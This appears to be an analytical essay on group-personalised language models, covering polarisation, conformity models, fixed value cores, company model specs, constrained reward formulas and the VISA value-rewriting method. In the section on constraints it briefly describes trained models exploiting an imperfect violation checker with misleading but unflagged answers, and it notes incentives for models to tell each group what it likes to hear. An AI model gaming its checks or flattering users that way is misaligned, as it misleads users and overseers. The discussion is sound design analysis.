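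Experiments with people give the idea some support. Timoneda cites one in which conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. But the direction in which people's views shift depends on the model. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with a neutral, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT, and members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used. Giving everybody the same model would therefore tend to bring the parties' views closer, while giving liberals a liberal model and conservatives a conservative one would tend to move them further apart.

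A model may also become less able to correct people's mistakes once they think it belongs to the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, and found that warnings of political bias made it less persuasive.

Commercial incentives could make the values of group-tuned models more or less likely to diverge. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies build mainly for businesses, which need accurate answers, so chatbots draw people towards better sources than social media does. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply that a free product funded by advertisers earns money by capturing attention. Telling each group what it likes to hear is one way to hold its attention.

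### A model of when personalisation preserves variety

Even if shared models moderate opinion, they may reduce other differences between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) cites studies finding that help from language models makes people's writing, ideas and cultural style more alike. It also presents a mathematical model of when this happens and when personalisation prevents it.

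In their model, each author has a preferred style but moves part of the way towards the AI's style. The conformity λ says how far, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The AI learns in turn from what people write, and ρ is the share of that feedback that comes from the author it serves, with the rest coming from everybody. If all authors have the same λ, the difference between any two of them eventually settles at their original difference in preferred style multiplied by

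(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.5, a shared AI (ρ = 0) leaves people half as different from one another as they would like to be. They keep 67% of the difference they want if half of the feedback is personal, and all of it if the feedback is fully personal. Retraining a shared AI on its users' writing changes the style they converge on but not how similar they become.

The paper covers individuals, but the same equations work for groups if each group's AI learns from its members' average. Differences between the groups' averages then follow the formula above, while differences between members of the same group shrink to 1 − λ times their original size, as they would with one AI for everybody. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 1, the groups stay as far apart as before, but differences within each group halve. Group-specific models could therefore preserve variety across society while turning a broad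 spread of people into a few uniform groups.

Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people may conform too much to an AI's style. Suppose sounding like the AI has a benefit of 3 (because readers find the text clear), giving up one's own style has a penalty of 1, and being distinctive has a value of 1. Each author does best by moving two-thirds of the way to the AI's style. They would all be better off if everyone moved only halfway, because each author's distinctiveness also makes the others stand out, which no author takes into account.

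These results all concern the style of language. Extending them to values is only an analogy, because people who write alike can still disagree. The researchers also haven't yet fitted the model to real writing.

### Is moral diversity worth preserving?

If everyone uses a single model, its moral mistakes affect everyone. If five models each had a 20% chance of the same mistake and their errors were independent, all five would make it only 0.03% of the time, and people could learn from the disagreement. But adapters on one base model aren't independent, because they share the base model's errors, so groups inside one service would provide less protection than separately developed models.

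Giving models different values can also protect minorities. If a single model is trained on everyone's pooled preferences, a religious community with an unusual view of family duty will always be outvoted, however reasonable its view is. Hall, a researcher whose work the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, sees another advantage in offering models with different political views, which is that no company would seem to dictate values to everyone and people would feel less coerced. That argument depends on people choosing their model, which the members of a cluster haven't done.

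Hall also worries that people would pick models that only confirm what they already believe, and the Manhattan Institute warns that politically varied AI systems could deepen polarisation for the same reason. Two groups whose models hold opposing views make society more varied than one group would, but each person may hear only one side. A shared model that fairly sets out the main positions exposes every user to more disagreement, though it may serve users less well when they want advice from within their own tradition. On a moral question where thoughtful people differ, a service could do both by answering from the user's own outlook, saying that it is doing so, and offering the strongest opposing view.

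## Which values should stay the same for everyone?

Even strong supporters of personalization want part of a model's behavior to be the same for all users. Gârbacea, for example, wants models to keep to the same facts and safety rules whatever a user prefers. People disagree about how large this shared part should be and who should choose it.

### How much should vary?

Gârbacea would personalise by default, with exceptions, and divides behavior into three categories:

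| Category | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Adapt to the user |
| Vary with safeguards | Value-laden topics, emotional situations, vulnerable people | Adapt only with transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns |
| Fixed | Facts, safety-critical information, content that harms other people | Same for everyone |

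The test is whether a behavior mainly affects the user or also affects others. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. That was true in the earlier 70/30 example, but only because the system sorted everyone correctly. Moral and political disputes, such as the one over abortion, mostly fall into the middle category. Transparency and user control would let people know that a model is adapting to their politics, but whether it should adapt would remain an open question.

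Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed fixed bounds in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), before PRISM-X. They divide the rules by who sets them. Governments set the outermost limits, such as bans on illegal content. Companies and other organisations can add their own restrictions and requirements, and users can adapt whatever is left. This makes clear who is answerable for each rule, but not which rules they should make. For example, a government could use the outermost limits to ban criticism of itself.

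A third position is to keep one public standard on contested questions. Everyone who asks whether abortion should be legal would then get the same answer, which could be a stated position, a refusal or a neutral summary. The argument for this is that people would know what to expect, be treated equally and be able to hold the company to account. Gârbacea replies that personalisation is compatible with shared standards, and that today's models already behave inconsistently. This is a good reply for tone and length, since an auditor can still check the facts in a friendly answer. It is weaker for value judgements, because a public standard is meant to keep those consistent. Group models would also take more work to audit, since an auditor who asks one shared model 1,000 questions would need to ask 20,000 to cover 20 group models.

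But a public standard can also influence people. Gârbacea cites research that found a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models, and takes this as evidence that shared models suppress variety of opinion. Some of the writers may instead have stayed neutral because they had read good arguments for the other side.

### One model that sets out several views

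A model can also be pluralistic without treating users differently. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" model, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions acceptable in public debate), presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective someone selects, and a distributional model gives each answer about as often as a particular population does. Group-specific models are a form of steerable pluralism, while GDPO, which picks a belief before answering, is distributional.

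An Overton model doesn't need to sort its users into groups, so nobody can end up in the wrong one, and minority views appear in everyone's answers. But a survey of five traditions takes longer to read and may not help someone who has to decide soon.

Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If a fifth of a country believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, the second criterion could lead a model to include that belief in its answer. A developer could avoid this by using only the first criterion for factual questions, but would then have to decide which questions are factual.

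### What could justify a fixed core?

The most familiar justification for keeping a value the same for everyone is preventing harm to third parties. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to restrict adults' freedom. This clearly rules out helping someone to build a bomb. But many choices that look private affect other people, such as a parent's decision about vaccinating a child. Counting every such effect would leave little to personalise, while counting only direct and serious harm would leave a good deal of misinformation outside the shared values.

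Keeping facts the same for every user needs a separate justification, because some false beliefs harm only the person who holds them, or nobody. One argument is that people need accurate information to pursue almost anything they value. For example, a parent who distrusts vaccines and one who trusts them both want their children to be healthy, so both need accurate information about vaccines. However, facts don't determine how much weight people should give to health, freedom or tradition.

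Basing the shared values on fundamental rights could protect people from their own group. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires free and full consent to marriage, so shared values based on it would stop a group's model from telling young adults to marry whoever their parents choose. But the declaration was written mainly for governments, and rights can conflict, as freedom of religion and equal treatment sometimes do.

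The last option is to include a rule in the core only if most people in every group accept it, whatever their reasons. The size of the core would then depend on the number of groups. If each group had an independent 95% chance of accepting a rule, five groups would all accept it 77% of the time, but 20 groups only 36% of the time. Requiring every group's agreement would also let a group that mistreats people veto a rule that protects them.

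### Relativists, realists and political liberals

A moral relativist thinks that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a framework, such as a particular society's, so no core set of values could be correct for everyone. But relativists don't have to leave every group alone, because a universal duty of tolerance can't follow from the claim that there are no universal duties, as Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972). A relativist could accept a core as a useful agreement between people who have to live together. Relativism also gives little support to the values of a statistical cluster, since its members may share a preference for short answers but no customs.

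A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If cruelty to children is wrong, a rule against it belongs in the core even if some group approves of cruelty. But even if some moral claims are true, a company may not know which ones. A cautious realist might fix only the clearest moral claims and leave the rest open, so people can discover their mistakes. Realists can also accept different advice for different people, since what someone owes their parents may depend on what they have promised.

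Political liberals, following John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), expect reasonable people to keep disagreeing about religion and how to live. They look for basic political rules that people can accept from within their own outlooks, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. The values they would keep the same for everyone are those that protect basic liberties and equal citizenship, but a model could still give Catholic and secular users different advice about a good life. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and a company could argue that its case is different because its customers are free to leave. That argument is weaker if a few companies supply most people's advice.

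A company that writes a core has to take sides in these arguments, even if it tries not to. It decides which claims count as settled facts, which moral disputes count as open, and what the model does when no rule applies. Letting users decide everything is also a choice of values, because it puts individual preference above the authority of a family or religious community. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the public rules for its models, OpenAI accepts that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is value-laden and that a more intelligent model would not remove the need to make that decision. Gârbacea wants the bounds to come from transparent deliberation that people can contest, as laws do. A company could hold such deliberations and still make the final decision itself.

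### Three requests

Suppose one user asks for a shorter answer. Another, who is 24, asks whether to obey their parents, who want them to turn down a job abroad. A third says that a well-tested vaccine is unsafe and asks the model to agree. The positions would probably lead to these answers:

| Position | Shorter answer | Obeying one's parents | Unsafe vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalise by default | Shorten it | Advise from the user's own values, and say so | Correct the claim |
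| Three tiers of rules | Shorten it, unless the organisation has set a length | Follow the user's values, unless the organisation requires neutrality | Correct the claim if the law or the organisation requires it |
| One public standard | Shorten it | Give everyone the same advice or neutral summary | Correct the claim |
| Range of reasonable views | Shorten it, if the main views still fit | Explain several views of what adult children owe their parents | Correct the claim and explain any real uncertainty |

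A group's preference for short answers is easy to satisfy unless a short answer would leave out something important, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller. The model would then have to include the warning, even for a group that dislikes warnings, because its core values should stay the same for everyone.

The positions differ most on the question about the parents. The third-party test doesn't settle it, because the decision affects the parents as well as the user. If the user values family duty, advice that assumes independence matters most is no more neutral than advice that assumes the opposite. So it seems reasonable to answer from the user's own outlook, as long as the user has made that outlook clear and the model isn't inferring it from a cluster. The answer should change if the parents are threatening violence, because the user's safety is at stake and most traditions that teach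 obedience also recognise limits to it.

The answer about the vaccine can depend on the user's circumstances without depending on their preferences. Doctors generally avoid giving live vaccines to people with severely weakened immune systems, so the accurate answer is different for those people. The tone can also vary, since one group may want trial figures and another may want to know why people it trusts chose the vaccine. But a group's model shouldn't express more doubt about the vaccine because the group rewards doubt.

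### What companies let users change

OpenAI has a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, mostly against contributing to catastrophic risks, physical harm or lawbreaking. Everything else is a default. A model can adjust its tone and style based on context, but it may change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly asks, so that they don't shift unnoticed.

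This distinction matters for group-specific models because they learn from feedback and similarity between users, not from explicit instructions. A developer who followed the rule could use a group's feedback to adjust length and tone, but not to make the model less objective. However, the rule lets users openly ask for a different factual stance, which Gârbacea would not allow.

OpenAI also promises that, in its own products, it will never use system messages, a developer's background instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise wouldn't cover a group adapter, which changes a model without a system message, but the default on objectivity would still apply. The rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow them.

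Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, combines a short list of absolute prohibitions with adjustable defaults. For instance, users can ask for swearing or harsh feedback. On contested political questions, Claude's default is to give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion, though businesses that build on Claude can change this within limits. Under the constitution, Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear, even to people who won't welcome it.

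Microsoft's draft code of conduct explicitly takes priority over the policies of operators (the organisations that build products on the models), which in turn take priority over users' preferences, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). A model should fail at its task rather than meaningfully violate the code. Microsoft opened the draft for consultation in September 2026 and was not yet using it in training. It planned to release a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027.

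The draft applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis points out that the code applies to particular models rather than to whole products. Users of a product that uses models from several developers could therefore get answers under different rules without knowing it.

### A constraint on every group's reward

Publishing a core doesn't ensure that a group's model will follow it. A developer can build the core into training by limiting how far each group's model may go to please its members. Gârbacea proposes something like this in words, maximising users' satisfaction subject to constraints that keep exposing them to diverse views. One way to write it as a formula is to choose the model for group g that maximises

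average of r_g(answer) − β × (drift from the shared model)

subject to: average of c_k(answer) ≤ ε_k, for every rule k

Here r_g is the group's reward, and c_k scores how badly an answer breaks rule k, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The tolerance ε_k is the same for every group. Suppose the rule is to avoid false claims about vaccines, and a group that distrusts vaccines has these invented rewards:

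| Answer | Group's reward | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the vaccine is unsafe | 1.0 | 1 |
| Corrects the claim and addresses the worry behind it | 0.6 | 0 |
| Corrects the claim bluntly | 0.2 | 0 |

If we ignore the drift penalty, the unconstrained model always agrees that the vaccine is unsafe, while the constrained model with a tolerance of zero always gives the second answer. Another group might prefer the blunt correction, which the constraint would also allow, so the two groups would get the same facts in different answers.

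With a tolerance of 5%, the best model gives the false answer 5% of the time and the second answer 95%, for an average reward of 0.62. The constraint limits only the average, so its effect depends on which questions and users the developer averages over. If the 5% applies across all of the group's questions, and 2% of them are about vaccines, the model could give the false answer to every vaccine question. If it applies across all users, a group with 3% of users could get false answers to everything. The developer therefore has to set the limit separately for each group and each important topic.

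Constraints are hard to train on directly, so developers often subtract a penalty, λ × c, from the reward. With λ at 0.5, the false answer scores 0.5 and the second one 0.6, so the penalty works. But if the group's preferences were twice as strong, the false answer would win, 1.5 to 1.2. A fixed penalty is therefore most likely to fail for the groups that most want to break the rule. Developers usually address this by raising λ for as long as the model violates the limit.

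The violation score can also be wrong. It normally comes from another model, and training favors any answer that the group likes and that model doesn't flag. A checker that looks for false statements could miss an answer that misleads by listing every rare side effect without saying how rare they are. Training on one topic can change the model's answers on others, so the developer would also need to test the finished model on topics that the constraint didn't cover.

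Two constraints can even be impossible to satisfy together. If one rule requires the model to state facts plainly and another forbids contradicting religious beliefs, a question about the age of the Earth may have no acceptable answer. The developer then has to decide which rule takes priority, because that ranking can't be derived mathematically.

### Staying close to the shared model

A simpler method drops the constraints and relies on the drift penalty. The shared model then serves as the core, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the group models close to it. The formula for the best group model is the same as in ordinary RLHF, with the shared model as the starting model.

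Suppose the shared model gives short answers half the time and agrees with the false claim about the vaccine 1% of the time. A group prefers short answers to long ones by a reward gap of 0.4, and prefers the false answer to the gentle correction by the same amount. With only those two options in each case, the group's model would behave as follows:

| β | Short answers (50% in the shared model) | False answers (1% in the shared model) |
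|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 36% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |

With a weak drift penalty, the model adopts the style the group wants but gives many false answers. Strengthening the penalty keeps answers accurate but blocks most of the change in style. The developer could use a strong penalty for sensitive topics and a weak one for others, but would first have to decide which topics are sensitive, as with pooling feedback. The penalty also preserves the shared model's mistakes, including any bias towards the majority that it learned from pooled feedback.

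### Separating knowledge from values

Another approach is to freeze the model that supplies the facts and train a smaller one to rewrite its answers with adjusted values. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *VISA* and report that even training on mathematics, medicine or law shifts a model's measured values.

A detector first scores the original answer on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and self-direction. A translator turns an instruction, such as "make this more traditional", into a change in those scores. If an answer scores 0.2 for tradition and 0.5 for self-direction, and the instruction implies changes of +0.6 and −0.3, the target is 0.8 and 0.2. The rewriter then produces a new answer, and GRPO trains it with the reward

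total reward = (cosine similarity to the target values + 1) + consistency with the original answer

The consistency score comes from a model that checks whether each answer follows from the other. These are some of the results on the test set, where 1 is the best score in both columns:

| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Match to target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.67 |
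| Qwen3-4B with VISA training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

VISA training greatly improved the small model's consistency but only slightly improved its match to the target values. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of returning the original answer unchanged. That baseline would be perfectly consistent and might match the target fairly well, because the target is only a shift from the original answer's scores. In human evaluations, VISA's rewrites won 57% of comparisons, so people apparently saw some benefit.

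The method has two weaknesses as a way to enforce a core. First, its reward is a sum, not a constraint, so a better match to the values can make up for lost facts. A rewrite with a value match of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.5 gets a reward of 2.4, while one with a match of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.85 gets only 2.35. Second, the consistency score compares the rewrite only with the original answer, so if the base model is wrong about a vaccine, a faithful rewrite repeats the error.

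Keeping rewrites consistent with the base model's answers can preserve its moral conclusions as well as its facts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the rewriter kept all the main advice about prioritising tasks and changed only the framing. If the base model told the 24-year-old to take the job abroad, a consistent rewrite for a traditional group would probably still recommend it, but in terms of family duty. The frozen model's moral views would then become part of the core without anyone choosing them, and users might trust the advice more because it seems to come from their own tradition.

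Chen and colleagues also used the rewriter to prepare training data for mathematics, searching for values that would keep the trained model close to the original. In an 8-billion-parameter model, values drifted 43% less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was nearly the same (57.6% against 57.7%). This supports the narrower claim that developers can teach a model a subject while changing its values less.

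### Seeing, correcting and leaving a group

Users can't object to being placed in a group they don't know about. Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, get an explanation of its behavior, and opt out. Preferences people enter themselves should override inferred ones. These controls are simpler for an individual profile than for a group.

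To make membership visible, a service has to describe the group meaningfully. Users can check a description such as "your answers are short and assume that you can program", whereas "you are in group 14" is useless to them. A label such as "prefers religious advice" would also be informative, but it could expose a sensitive guess to anyone who saw the screen. The service could instead show how the group's answer differs from the shared model's.

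Moving a user to another group is an easy correction, but changing the group's description is harder because it affects all the other members. If 299 people want long explanations and one doesn't, that person needs a setting that overrides the group's description, and the description should stay the same.

Gârbacea also suggests that a system should ask when it is unsure what someone prefers. In the earlier example, answer C was worth 0.6 to everyone, while each group's favorite was worth 1 to its own members and 0 to the others. A group's favorite therefore has a higher expected value than C only if the system is more than 60% sure that the user belongs to that group. Below that, it should ask or give C.

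Opting out of a group model is only useful if the shared model is good. A company that put all its effort into group models could let people leave their group but give them little reason to do so. If the members who fit a group worst opt out, the feedback from those who remain also becomes more uniform, so the company should track how many leave and why.

Many people never change default settings, so it matters whether grouping is on by default. A service could use groups to adjust style unless people opt out, but to adjust value judgements only if they opt in. This would resemble OpenAI's distinction between what a model may infer from context and what a user has to request. The developer would still have to test whether the style groups were getting different moral advice, because a preference for directness or deference can be correlated with other values.
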